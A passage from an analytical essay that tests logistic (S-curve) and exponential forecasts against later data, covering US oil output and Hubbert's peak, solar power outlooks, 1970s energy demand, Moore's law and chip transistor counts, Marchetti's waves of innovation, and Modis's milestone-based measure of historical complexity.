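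| 1970 | 1985 | 2008 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, calculates that oil output in 2019 was more than six times what Hubbert's higher curve implied. Deming puts cumulative production at 239 billion barrels by the end of 2021. Adding the next four years gives about 258 billion, which is above both of Hubbert's totals and the ceiling implied by Modis's fit. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that output will rise further, from 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025 to 14.3 million in 2027.

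The amount of oil in the ground had not changed. Hubbert's estimate of 150 billion barrels covered only the oil that companies could extract with 1956 methods, which recovered about a third of the oil present. He expected better methods to raise this share, but too slowly to affect the date of the peak within 10 or 15 years. He was right about those years, but he wrongly thought that later improvements would only soften the decline.

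Estimates of recoverable oil can rise greatly, as they did for the Bakken formation in North Dakota and Montana. In 1995 the US Geological Survey (USGS) estimated that companies could still find and extract 151 million barrels there. USGS's *3 to 4.3 Billion Barrels of Technically Recoverable Oil Assessed* (2008) gives an average estimate of 3.65 billion, about 25 times as much, and attributes the increase to new geological models, better drilling and recent discoveries. MPR News' *ND oil patch is bigger than thought, new USGS report says* (2013) reports that the estimate had since doubled to 7.4 billion, mainly because USGS added a neighbouring formation. North Dakota produced 421 million barrels in 2025, nearly three times the 1995 estimate for the Bakken.

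The EIA calculates the recoverable shale oil resource by multiplying the area with potential by the number of wells per square mile and the oil each well will yield. A formation covering 1,000 square miles, with four wells per square mile that yield 500,000 barrels each, has a resource of 2 billion barrels. If companies learn to fit six wells into each square mile and get 600,000 barrels from each, the resource in the same rock rises to 3.6 billion. EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) puts the country's remaining recoverable oil at 310 billion barrels at the start of 2024, and warns that production by 2050 could exceed the listed resource because technology will keep adding to it. Adding past production brings the total to around 560 billion barrels, almost four times Hubbert's main estimate.

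Hubbert wrote in his paper that production of a finite resource could pass through "one or several maxima", but he drew only one for the United States. His own example of Illinois had two separate oil peaks, the second much higher than the first because prospectors began using seismographs there in 1937. Ohio was his example of a state with a single peak, in about 1896, followed by a long decline. Its output passed the old record in 2019 and almost doubled by 2025, to 51 million barrels.

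Hubbert's model did predict a peak that other methods could easily have missed, so Deming goes too far in concluding that it was flawed from the beginning and had little or no predictive value. But he is right that a finite total does not determine the number of peaks. Richard Gonzalez, a critic of Hubbert, argued in 1957 that better techniques and new discoveries would make 150 to 200 billion barrels look conservative, and cited a government estimate of 300 billion.

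### A second curve for shale

Modis called shale oil a "mutation" and fitted it with a separate logistic curve from the one for older methods. Using data up to May 2018, he placed the midpoint of the shale curve in February 2021, give or take a year and a half. He forecast total US output of 4.06 billion barrels in 2020, close to the actual 4.15 billion. For 2025 he forecast 2.90 billion, but actual output was 4.96 billion, 71% higher.

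Modis's curves for shale oil and other oil both fell too soon. He expected shale output to drop from 3.0 billion barrels in 2020 to 2.0 billion in 2025, but it was 3.04 billion in 2023, according to EIA's *How much shale (tight) oil is produced in the United States?*, and higher in 2024. He expected other oil to fall below 1.1 billion barrels by 2020 and to 0.9 billion by 2025, but it came to about 1.7 billion in 2023.

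The forecast for other oil could miss despite a margin of only 2.8% on the curve's ceiling because, near the end of a logistic curve, the forecast for a single year can be wrong by half even when the total is almost exactly right. Modis put the ceiling near 250 billion barrels, so 2.8% is 7 billion barrels, or about eight years of output at the rate he forecast for 2025.

Prices also affect how much oil companies extract, but Modis deliberately left them out because he considers them too erratic to follow a natural growth process. The American benchmark price averaged $84 a barrel through August 2026, up from $65 in 2025. EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) attributes growth in the Permian Basin, the largest shale region, to higher prices. Wells there needed roughly $63 to $69 a barrel to break even. A price increase can therefore add to total production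 by making more fields worth drilling.

Shale may still have its own ceiling. In most of the EIA's long-term scenarios, US crude output starts to decline after 2030, partly because wells drilled closer together each produce less and partly because Americans use less oil. If that happens, Modis's second curve will have had the right general shape but peaked about ten years too early.

### Solar power: outlooks that levelled off

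Official outlooks for solar power underestimated growth for years, without fitting any S-curve. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes the best known of these in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. The IEA uses a large computer model of the energy system to project what utilities and households will build, based on assumptions about costs, policies and demand. The outlooks are therefore not evidence against logistic fits, although their error is similar. In one edition after another, the main scenario had the world adding about as much solar capacity each year as it had just added, or less. On a logistic curve, additions stop rising at the midpoint, so each outlook in effect placed the midpoint in the present.

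In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the IEA expected 244 gigawatts by 2030, which meant adding about 11 gigawatts a year. The world added about 17 gigawatts in 2010, and total capacity passed 244 gigawatts in 2016, fourteen years early. The Economist reported these figures in June 2024. It also reported the energy analyst Nat Bullard's calculation that, for most of the 2010s, installations typically beat the IEA's five-year forecasts by 235%. In 2024 the world added almost 600 gigawatts.

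The IEA answers that its scenarios show what would follow from policies governments have already adopted or announced, and are not forecasts. This is a fair reply for a single edition, but governments kept renewing their support and solar panels kept getting cheaper, so a scenario that assumed otherwise every year was a poor guide for anyone deciding what to build.

Much of the error came from underestimating how fast costs would fall. In a 2022 article in Joule, Rupert Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate lowers costs by 23%, while the actual rate lowers them by 80%. Many energy models also included a minimum cost for solar power or a maximum speed for its growth.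 These limits acted as premature ceilings, although nobody had estimated them from a curve.

In a 2021 paper in Nature Energy, Aleh Cherp and colleagues fitted S-curves to solar and wind power in individual countries and looked for countries where growth had stopped accelerating. In a typical country where it had, solar power at its fastest grew each year by 0.6% of the total electricity supply, and onshore wind by 0.8%. The solar figure was between 0.4% and 0.9% in half of these countries. Countries that started later moved through the early stages faster but did not reach higher maximum growth rates. The team concluded that many climate scenarios would be hard to achieve. In half of those scenarios, solar power grew by more than 1.4% of the world's electricity supply per year.

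This use of S-curves is more careful than forecasting a final ceiling, because once growth has stopped accelerating, its top speed is easier to observe than its ceiling. The study also showed that grids, permits and local opposition can slow growth long before the supply of sunlight does. But growth worldwide has since been faster than in the typical country in the study. Solar power rose from about 7% of global electricity in 2024 to 8.7% in 2025, a gain of more than 1.5 points. In the United States, the EIA expects solar's share to rise by about a point a year, from 7% in 2025 to 9% in 2027.

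A country can also appear to have passed the midpoint of its S-curve and then speed up again. Germany added about 8 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2012 but less than 2 gigawatts a year in the middle of the decade, after the government cut subsidies. A logistic curve fitted in 2016 would have shown growth nearly finished at around 40 gigawatts. Then panels became much cheaper, electricity prices jumped, and Germany added more than 15 gigawatts in 2023. It passed 100 gigawatts in early 2025.

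### Energy demand in the 1970s: growth that stopped

American forecasters of the 1970s made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much energy the country would use in 2000. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compares the outcome with dozens of these forecasts, which the Department of Energy had collected. The country used 105 exajoules in 2000, which was at the very bottom of the forecast range and lower than almost every forecaster had considered plausible. One exception was Amory Lovins, who expected much less growth in total demand than most, though his forecast for renewable energy was far too high.

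Forecasts that extended past growth were especially inaccurate for electricity. Before 1973, American electricity use grew by about 7% a year, which doubles it every ten years. At that rate, use would have risen more than sixfold by 2000, but it only doubled. Higher energy prices after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 led people and companies to use energy more efficiently, and the growth rate fell to a few per cent a year.

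Fitting a logistic curve to electricity use in 1973 would hardly have helped forecasters, because decades of steady exponential growth had shown no sign of a ceiling. Craig and colleagues criticize the forecasters less for missing the oil shocks than for being too sure that nothing like them would happen. They also say that the Atomic Energy Commission designed a 1962 forecast of rising electricity demand to make the case for nuclear power plants, and combined it with optimistic estimates of what those plants would cost.

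### Which error costs more

Forecasts that extend growth too far can leave customers paying for power plants they don't need. US utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear reactor orders, mostly in the 1970s and early 1980s. In Washington State, a group of public utilities started building five reactors because it expected demand to keep rising quickly. It finished one, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the others. Soaring construction costs and interest rates also contributed, but with accurate demand forecasts the utilities would have had little reason to start so many reactors at once.

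The harm from predicting a ceiling too early is harder to measure because much of it is what nobody built in time. In 2023 the IEA found that at least 3,000 gigawatts of renewable power projects were waiting for a grid connection, about half of them at an advanced stage. A new solar farm can take a year or two to build, while a major transmission line often takes ten years or more, so a grid company that plans for flat solar additions cannot catch up quickly. Low forecasts were one cause of these queues, along with slow permits and speculative applications. Low forecasts also gave manufacturers outside China less reason to invest in an industry that China now dominates.

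Underestimating one source can also lead to building too much of another. Since its rapid move to solar power, Pakistan has had to pay for idle power stations and postpone deliveries of imported gas. In the 2000s, companies in the United States expected domestic gas production to run short, so they built terminals to import liquefied gas. Shale drilling then raised gas output as well as oil output, and owners converted several terminals for export. The EIA expects the country to export about 18 billion cubic feet of liquefied gas a day in 2026.

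Deming argues that false fears of oil scarcity led governments to waste money on alternatives and conservation. He gives no total, and he counts as waste some measures that reduced pollution and dependence on imports. No reliable estimate shows which kind of error has cost more overall, so a planner has to compare them for each decision.

Suppose an extra unit of capacity costs $1 million if it turns out to be unnecessary, and lacking it costs $3 million if it turns out to be needed. The planner should keep adding units until the chance of needing the next one falls to 25%, because at that point the expected costs of building it and not building it are equal (0.75 × $1 million = 0.25 × $3 million). If the two costs are swapped, the planner should stop at 75%, and will build much less from the same forecast. In both cases the planner needs a range of outcomes with probabilities, which neither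 a single curve with a ceiling nor a single exponential can provide.

Planners should worry more about overestimating growth when a project is large, slow to build and useful for only one purpose, as a nuclear reactor is. If demand is lower than expected, they cannot recover the money. One advantage of solar farms and batteries over reactors is that the investment can be divided into smaller stages, which reduces this risk.

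Planners should worry more about predicting a ceiling too early when a shortage would delay many other investments and the capacity would be useful in most futures. Transmission lines often meet both conditions because they can carry power from any source. Planners can also secure routes and permits early, which costs far less than construction, and wait to build until demand is clearer.

For climate policy, underestimating the oil supply is the more dangerous error. A government that expected scarcity to cut oil use would have less reason to cut it by other means, and companies could still extract some 300 billion barrels in the United States alone.

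## Microchips: one S-curve after another

Oil companies passed Hubbert's totals by switching to a new way of drilling. Kurzweil argues that computing has gone through such switches repeatedly, and that they keep its overall growth exponential or faster.

### Stacked S-curves

Kurzweil counts five computing technologies so far, from the electromechanical machines that tabulated the 1890 US census to integrated circuits. In the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he described how engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, then switched to the transistor, a different kind of device.

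Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, usually given as two years. Kurzweil treats it as the S-curve of only the fifth computing technology, the integrated circuit. In 2001 he expected that it would end by 2019, when parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide, and that three-dimensional circuits would follow.

A series of S-curves can add up to almost any overall path. Suppose each new technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last. If every technology takes ten years, the total grows tenfold per decade, which is exponential growth of 26% a year. If each takes less time than the one before, growth is super-exponential. If the ceilings are 10, 100, 500, 900 and 1,000, the total levels off too. (Some forecasters have proposed a related model for AI, in which the S-curves multiply each other.)

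Modis thinks the last of these paths, with a logistic envelope, is the normal one, and cites two published examples. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four phases over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. But there are only so many stable elements, and Italy has room for only so many railways, so both envelopes had to level off. Nobody has a comparable list of all possible ways to compute. The examples show that an envelope can be logistic, but not that the envelope for computing is near its ceiling. Kurzweil's four handovers don't settle the question either, since they could all belong to the early part of a very large S-curve.

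### Reading saturation from product life cycles

Modis has a method for finding a position on the envelope without measuring the envelope. He divides a large S-curve into smaller ones and calculates how long each lasts. The small curves are short at the beginning, longest around the midpoint of the large curve, and short again near the end. The table gives some of his results.

| Life cycle, relative to the longest | Saturation before the midpoint | Saturation after the midpoint |
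|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 31% | 69% |
| 41% | 20% | 80% |
| 30% | 13% | 87% |
| 20% | 5% | 95% |

Modis imagines a worker who loads computers onto trucks and notices that the product names change three times as often as they used to. Life cycles are therefore about 30% of their longest length, and Modis concludes that the technology is about 87% exhausted. But the same 30% also fits a technology that is only 13% exhausted, which could grow almost eightfold rather than by another 15%. The worker chooses 87% because the cycles used to be longer, but this is correct only if no even longer cycle is still to come.

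The table also assumes that the envelope is logistic. *Fractal aspects of natural growth*, the 1994 paper in which Modis first published the table, begins with a logistic curve and analyses it as a set of smaller logistic curves. The results therefore can't show whether a real series of products has a logistic envelope.

The table gives misleading answers when applied to growth without a ceiling. If each generation of a product is ten times as powerful as the last, and the generations take 10, 7, 5 and 3 years, growth is accelerating. But the latest generation took 30% as long as the longest, so the table implies 87% saturation. If every generation takes ten years, growth is exponential and the table always implies 50% saturation.

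Computing provides a real example. According to Kurzweil, the time it took computing speed per dollar to double had fallen from three years to one by 2001. If manufacturers had released a new model at each doubling, the table would have put computing at about 85% of its ceiling. Computing speed per dollar has since increased by a factor of thousands.

### Windows

In 2012 Modis applied the table to Microsoft's Windows operating systems, measuring each version's life cycle by the time until the next one. Windows XP had the longest cycle. Vista's was 57% as long, and Windows 7's would be 53% as long if Windows 8 arrived that year. Modis concluded that Windows technology would then be between 69% and 80% exhausted. He placed XP at the midpoint and expected the process to end by the late 2020s.

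Windows 8 did arrive in October 2012. But Windows 10 remained the newest version from July 2015 to October 2021, about a year longer than XP had. By the logic of the table, this moves the midpoint from XP to Windows 10, so Windows 7 now comes before the midpoint instead of after it. Because Windows 7 lasted about half as long as Windows 10, the estimate of where Windows stood in 2012 falls from 77% of its ceiling to roughly 23%.

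Neither figure means much, because nobody has defined what quantity is 23% or 77% complete. Microsoft also changed what a version was. From Windows 10 onward, it added many features through regular updates without changing the name. Modis could still be right that personal computer operating systems are a mature technology. He writes in the same passage that life cycles get longer as an industry matures, which fits Windows 10 well. But he then treats the shorter cycles after XP as signs of exhaustion, so he could have read either longer or shorter cycles as a sign of maturity.

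### Transistor counts after 2012

The same chapter contains Modis's curve for the number of transistors in Intel's microprocessors, which he required to level off by the late 2020s after growing at most eightfold. He called the date a conservative constraint because Moore expected an end around 2015. But Moore's expectations had changed little with time, since he expected five more generations in 1995 and still expected three later.

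He saw Poulson, an Intel server processor due in 2012, as early support for a slowdown. It had 3.1 billion transistors, so even on a generous reading his ceiling was about 25 billion.

A fair comparison has to separate dies from packages. A die is a single piece of silicon, but manufacturers now often join several in one package and advertise the combined transistor count. The table uses manufacturers' figures, except for the 2016 Intel chip, whose figure comes from the technical press.

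| Chip | Year | Transistors in package (billions) | Per die (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Poulson, processor | 2012 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Intel Broadwell-EP, processor | 2016 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Apple M3 Max, processor with graphics | 2023 | 92 | 92 |
| Nvidia GK110, graphics | 2012 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Nvidia GV100, graphics and AI | 2017 | 21 | 21 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, AI | 2024 | 208 | 104 |
| Nvidia Rubin, AI | 2026 | 336 | at most 168 |

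Modis was right that growth would slow. If Intel had kept doubling its transistor count every two years after Poulson, the count would have reached more than 12 billion in 2016. But growth did not stop within three doublings. Apple's single die has nearly four times as many transistors as the generous ceiling, although much of it is a graphics processor, which Poulson lacked. Nvidia's chips allow a closer comparison because they are all graphics processors or descendants of them, and their transistor count per die rose almost fifteenfold between 2012 and 2024.

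Nvidia's transistor count per die doubled about every three years before and after 2017. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate would have fallen noticeably during a fifteenfold rise. The record looks more like exponential growth that shifted to a lower rate.

Larger dies account for part of the increase. Nvidia's dies grew from about 560 to more than 800 square millimetres, close to the largest area that a standard lithography machine can print at once. The industry gets around this limit by joining dies in one package. Transistor counts can be misleading even for a single piece of silicon. In 2019 Cerebras made a chip from most of a silicon wafer, with 1.2 trillion transistors. It was 56 times the size of the largest graphics processor, so it had about 21 billion transistors in an area the size of that processor, no more than Nvidia's 2017 chip.

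Speed and cost followed different paths from the transistor count. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that circuits also ran twice as fast with each two-year doubling of the count, because electrons had less distance to travel. Fast desktop processors then ran at about 1.5 gigahertz (billion cycles per second). Doubling every two years would have brought them to about 6,000 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest reached only about 6. Extending the speed trend would therefore have produced a far larger error than Modis's, in the opposite direction. Clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips produced too much heat.

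The cost per transistor fell for decades, but since the early 2010s it has fallen much more slowly, and by some industry estimates it has hardly fallen at all. One reason is the cost of building a chip factory, which doubles about every four years according to "Rock's law", as described in *The real cost of sequencing*. Moore's law can therefore be ending for buyers who care about the price of each transistor while it continues for those who care about the number of transistors.

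Forecasts of the end of Moore's law often name a physical size. Edge's *Moore's Law* describes a general consensus that the law will fail once transistors are smaller than 5 nanometres. Manufacturers now sell chips from "3-nanometre" and "2-nanometre" processes, but these are product names, and the transistors' main parts are considerably larger. The forecast therefore remains unresolved.

The handover Kurzweil expected has only partly happened. Makers of flash memory now stack hundreds of layers of storage cells, but processors still have most of their transistors in a single layer. Graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once, contributed more to the recent gain in computing than any replacement for the silicon transistor.

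### Six waves of chip density

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, looked for S-curves within Moore's law. They counted transistors per square millimetre instead of per chip, so that larger dies would not inflate the figures. For each year from 1959 to 2013, they took the densest chip from Intel or its predecessor Fairchild. They found six waves. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three.

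The six waves fitted the data better than an exponential with one change of rate, even after a statistical penalty for the extra parameters. But the procedure favoured this result, because Burg and Ausubel set their initial values with an algorithm that looked for steep rises followed by flat stretches. Intel also introduces its manufacturing processes in generations, so the best chip of each year would improve in steps even if the underlying technology improved steadily.

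Burg and Ausubel estimated that the sixth wave would level off at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre, and thought in 2021 that another wave was due. Nvidia's main AI chip of 2022 had about 98 million, up from 13 million in its graphics chip of 2012. The increase is about the size of one more wave, so they were right about this, though the new chips came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, not Intel.

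They also fitted a larger logistic curve through the midpoints of the six waves, and concluded that density might saturate after one or two more waves. They called this a "speculative leap", and it is, because they fitted a curve with three adjustable constants to only six points. They note that the limits set by the laws of physics are many orders of magnitude away. Heat and the cost of research may limit density sooner.

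Demand could also set a ceiling. Modis expected people to stop wanting more computing power, as they had stopped wanting faster cars and thinner pocket calculators. Burg and Ausubel asked what market could be large enough to pay for the next wave, and suggested AI. Nvidia's growth since then supports their answer, but it also shows how hard such a ceiling is to estimate, since almost nobody in 2012 bought chips to train AI systems.

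### Marchetti's waves of innovation

In *Society as a Learning System*, Marchetti (1980) applied stacked S-curves to inventions of every kind and proposed that a society learns the way a child does. He showed that a child's vocabulary grows along a logistic curve towards about 2,500 words, and that chemists' discovery of some fifty elements between 1750 and 1850 followed a similar curve. He then turned to "basic innovations", which start a new industry, using a list by the German economist Gerhard Mensch that also dates the invention behind each innovation.

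Marchetti sorted the innovations into three waves and fitted a logistic curve to each. The last column is his forecast.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of inventions | 1775 | 1833 | 1905 | 1968 |
| Midpoint of innovations | 1828 | 1880 | 1937 | 1992 |
| Years for innovations to go from 10% to 90% | 47 | 33 | 23 | 16 |

The midpoints of the first three waves of innovation were about 55 years apart, so he put the midpoint of the fourth in 1992. Each wave was shorter than the last by a factor of about 1.42, so he expected the new one to take 16 years, from 1984 to 2000. He also expected the recession to end in 1984 and about 100 new industries to appear by the end of the century. Energy prices had peaked near the middle of each earlier wave, so he suggested that oil would soon become much cheaper.

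Some of this came true. The price of oil fell by about 70% in real terms between 1980 and 1986, and the world economy grew strongly in 1984. By then Marchetti had apparently become less confident. In March 1983, four months after the American recession had ended, he raised the possibility of another decade of recession in *Recession 1983. Ten More Years To Go?* (Marchetti, 1983). He named information technology and genetic engineering as obvious candidates for new industries, and both grew enormously. His other candidates included hydrogen-fuelled aircraft and synthetic fuels made with nuclear energy, which had not become industries by 2000.

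Nobody can check the figure of 100 industries without an agreed list, but the lull that should have followed is easier to judge. Marchetti warned sponsors of new farming methods that the next round was half a century away. If his rules are extended, the fifth wave reaches 10% only in about 2041 and its midpoint in 2047, so the first four decades of this century should produce few new industries. Smartphones, fracking, gene editing and generative AI make this prediction hard to believe, although a defender could assign the inventions behind some of them to the fourth wave.

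The evidence for the past waves is weaker than it looks, because many of the dates are a matter of choice. For the locomotive, Marchetti gives eleven possible events between 1769 and 1825. The list uses James Watt's low-pressure steam engine of 1769 as the invention and George Stephenson's locomotive factory of 1824 as the innovation, a delay of 55 years. Counting a locomotive that already ran on rails in 1813 as the invention would shorten the delay to 11 years. Marchetti also measured each wave as a percentage of its own total. Any cluster of events rises from 0% to 100% on that scale, usually in something like an S-shape.

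Later researchers have mostly not confirmed a regular cycle. In 2003 the economists Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen ran statistical tests on lists of basic innovations. They found more clustering than a simple random process would produce, but no fixed period between clusters. The standard economic literature has generally avoided long waves, according to an OpenMind essay that defends them. LePoire, in *Potential Economic and Energy Indicators of Inflection in Complexity*, is more sympathetic to them and builds on Marchetti's idea of a learning society. But he also cites patent studies suggesting that innovation peaked in the early twentieth century, which is hard to reconcile with waves that keep getting faster.

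### Forecasts tested on later data

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used earlier data on 53 technologies to forecast later data. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant average amount each year, plus a random shock, with no limit on how far the cost can fall. The shocks are permanent, so each forecast starts from the latest value instead of returning to an old trend line.

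It does have an error margin, which grows with time. In the simplest version, the variance of the forecast error is

σ²(τ + τ²/m),

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of data. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from uncertainty about the trend. With shocks of 15%, 20 years of data and a forecast 10 years ahead, the typical error is a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. Farmer and Lafond found that the errors for very different technologies followed the same distribution once they had adjusted for these quantities. A forecaster can therefore state how likely a slowdown is without having to say where growth will stop.

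Under Wright's law, a common alternative, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes an earlier comparison in which Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with an exponential trend close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law over the exponential trend. The two methods usually erred in the same direction, which is unsurprising because they are equivalent when production grows exponentially.

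Fewer tests have included S-curves. In 2012 Ashish Sood and colleagues compared nine models on 25 technologies. The best was a "step and wait" model, in which performance jumps, stays flat for a while and jumps again. It predicted better than the Gompertz curve, which is an S-curve. Moore's law did not hold for all the technologies. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a test that used data from 1970 to 2000 to forecast 2016. A model of interacting technologies beat both logistic curves and Moore's law. In another test, researchers fitted Moore's law to transistor counts up to 2014, and all the later counts through 2018 fell within the predicted range. Four years is too short to reveal much about a ceiling.

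These results support using an exponential with a wide error margin for forecasts of ten or twenty years, but they may make it look more accurate than it is. Researchers can collect long records only for technologies that stayed in use, so those that stalled early are probably missing.

Super-exponential curves do better on longer records, at least at fitting past data. In 2011 Béla Nagy and colleagues examined six measures of information technology, five of them dating back to the nineteenth century. They could reject exponential growth for all six, but not growth with shrinking doubling times.

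Kurzweil's 2001 formula extended such a curve and produced a forecast that was too high. It has computing speed per dollar doubling every 1.2 years in 2000 and every 0.9 years in 2023, and it gives about 11,000 trillion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023. In late 2022, a graphics card capable of 660 trillion low-precision operations per second sold for $1,600, or a little over $900 in 2000 dollars. The formula was therefore too high by a factor of about 15, and the error would be larger for higher-precision calculations. With a constant doubling time of 1.2 years after 2000, the forecast would have been too high by a factor of only about two.

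## Counting milestones to measure the pace of history

Transistor counts and computing speeds describe one industry over about a century. Modis claims that change in general is near its peak, so he needed a measure that covers all of history, and he used lists of great events. Change is speeding up if the gaps between these events shrink and slowing down if they start to widen.

### From 302 dates to 28 milestones

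Modis first tried the idea on 20 events that he and some colleagues had brainstormed. A logistic curve described them well, but critics objected that the choice of events might be biased. For his 2002 study in *Technological Forecasting & Social Change*, he collected twelve lists from other sources and added one of his own. The lists include a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History, several lists on human evolution, and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", which compresses the history of the universe into a single year. The Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer sent him a list without dates, and Modis supplied them.

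He collected 302 dates from the lists and sorted them into time intervals that grow longer towards the past on a logarithmic scale, each set to hold one cluster of dates. He took the peak of each cluster as a milestone. This produced 28 milestones, from the Big Bang through the origin of life, the first stone tools and the invention of writing to the Internet, which he dated to 1995.

The sorting makes the acceleration look more regular. If each interval is half as long as the one before it and supplies one milestone, the gaps between milestones will also roughly halve. But the acceleration also appears in the separate lists, so the sorting alone doesn't produce it.

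### Complexity as the inverse of waiting time

Modis wanted to know how much "complexity" each milestone added to the world. He found no agreed way to measure complexity, so he started from a definition of importance:

importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone.

His reasoning was that a milestone matters more if it changes more, and also if the new situation lasts longer. He then assumed that all 28 milestones are equally important, which gives

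complexity added = constant / waiting time.

For example, Modis dates the industrial revolution to about 1777, modern physics to 1900, and a cluster containing the transistor, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA to 1950. The first gap is 123 years and the second is 50, so by his measure, modern physics added about 2.5 times as much complexity as the industrial revolution.

The results are stranger over longer periods. The first cells with nuclei appeared about 2.1 billion years ago, and the next milestone came 1.1 billion years later. The 1950 milestone was followed by another after 45 years, so by this measure it added about 24 million times as much complexity as the first cells with nuclei did. "Complexity" here means only how often milestones occur. The method doesn't examine cells or transistors, and the curves describe only the milestones' dates.

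Modis plots complexity against milestone number, from 1 to 28, rather than time. On a 15-billion-year time axis, almost all the recent milestones would overlap at the right-hand edge, and neither an exponential nor a logistic curve could fit them. To make a forecast, he reads the complexity of the next milestone off the curve and converts it back into a waiting time.

A logistic curve on this axis is symmetrical, so the intervals between milestones after its midpoint mirror those before it. From this, Modis concluded that the universe is about halfway through its life, with roughly another 15 billion years left. The milestones are events that matter to people on Earth, so they are poor evidence for the lifespan of the universe. Modis also describes a final state in which black holes have evaporated, which physicists expect to take vastly longer than 15 billion years.

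In a later defence, *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) compares history to cream mixing into coffee. The cup is easy to describe before and after the mixing, but hard to describe during it. He cites a simulation by Scott Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette in which complexity rises and falls in this way. The simulation supports the idea that complexity eventually declines in a closed system, but the Earth is not closed, because it receives energy from the sun. The simulation also cannot show when human societies would reach their peak complexity.

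### Two curves for the same dates

Let X be the number of the milestone and C the complexity it adds, in units that make the waiting time 1/C years. Modis fitted an exponential,

C = e^(0.7554X − 23.749),

and the life-cycle curve of a logistic,

C = aM / [(1 + e^(−a(X − X₀)))(1 + e^(a(X − X₀)))],

with a = 0.7735, M = 0.1375 and a midpoint, X₀, of 27.89. This midpoint falls between the milestones of 1950 and 1995, at about 1990.

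| | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 28.3 | 20.2 |
| Degrees of freedom | 25 | 24 |
| Confidence level | 30% | 70% |
| Next milestones | 2009, 2015, 2018 | 2033, 2078, 2146 |

The degrees of freedom are the number of data points minus the number of fitted constants. There are 27 data points because the 28th milestone has no complexity value until the 29th arrives. The confidence level is the chance of a fit at least this bad if the curve is correct. A level of 30% is too high to reject the exponential, and both curves pass this test.

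A direct comparison with the exponential favours the logistic more strongly. The logistic's one extra constant lowers chi-square by 8.1. If the true curve were exponential and Modis's error estimates were right, an improvement that large would occur less than 1% of the time. This result depends heavily on the error estimates, which Modis warns leave out some sources of error, including disputed dates and the assumption that all milestones are equally important.

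He also argues from common sense. If the exponential held, each wait would be 47% as long as the one before, so within 25 years milestones would be arriving five days apart, and soon afterwards there would be infinitely many. This is a good reason to expect the exponential to fail, but not to prefer the logistic to a steady pace or a milder acceleration, which would also avoid the absurdity.

The forecast dates in the table come from the 2024 paper, which counts from the Internet milestone of 1995. The original article counted from 2000, so its logistic dates were 2038, 2083 and 2152.

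Kurzweil reached the opposite conclusion from the same milestones. He plotted the time from each milestone to the next against the milestone's age, on logarithmic axes, and got a nearly straight line. His chart covers about ten powers of ten, so a reader can hardly see the difference between a wait of 29 years and one of 45. Modis's case for a slowdown depends largely on a difference of that size.

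### The last data point

Modis acknowledged in 2024 that his two fitted curves describe the data about equally well except for the most recent point. The table compares the last five intervals between his milestones with those calculated from each curve.

| Milestone | Actual wait | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of Rome, zero and decimals | 901 years | 587 | 432 |
| Renaissance, printing | 316 years | 276 | 210 |
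| Industrial revolution | 123 years | 130 | 108 |
| Modern physics, cars, aeroplanes | 50 years | 61 | 62 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 45 years | 29 | 42 |

The exponential comes at least as close as the logistic to the first four waits, but the logistic comes closer to the last. This pattern agrees with what Modis says, although he fitted his curves to averages across the lists, so his data points differ somewhat from these waits.

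The last wait also has the weakest data. Modis usually estimated the error on a milestone from the spread of dates around it. For 1950 and 1995 he had only the dates on his own list, so he arbitrarily gave such points the average error of the others. If the true error on the last wait is twice that average, the wait should count only a quarter as much in chi-square, and most of the logistic's advantage could disappear.

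Adding one more event could reverse the result. Kurzweil's list includes the personal computer, fourteen years before the World Wide Web. If Modis had counted it as a milestone of about 1978, the two waits after 1950 would have been 28 and 17 years, which is closer to the exponential's 29 and 13 than to the logistic's 42 and 38. Modis could reply that the personal computer was less important than the transistor, but he has no measurement of importance to support that judgement.

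The list also contains an earlier slowdown that did not last. Around 1460, the last four waits between milestones had been 6,093, 2,470, 997 and 901 years. The second and third were each about 40% as long as the one before, but the fourth was 90% as long. By 1995 the last four waits had been 316, 123, 50 and 45 years, and the ratios were nearly the same, at 39%, 41% and 90%. An analyst using the same milestones and method in the Renaissance would probably have concluded that the pace of change was peaking, but the next wait was only 316 years.

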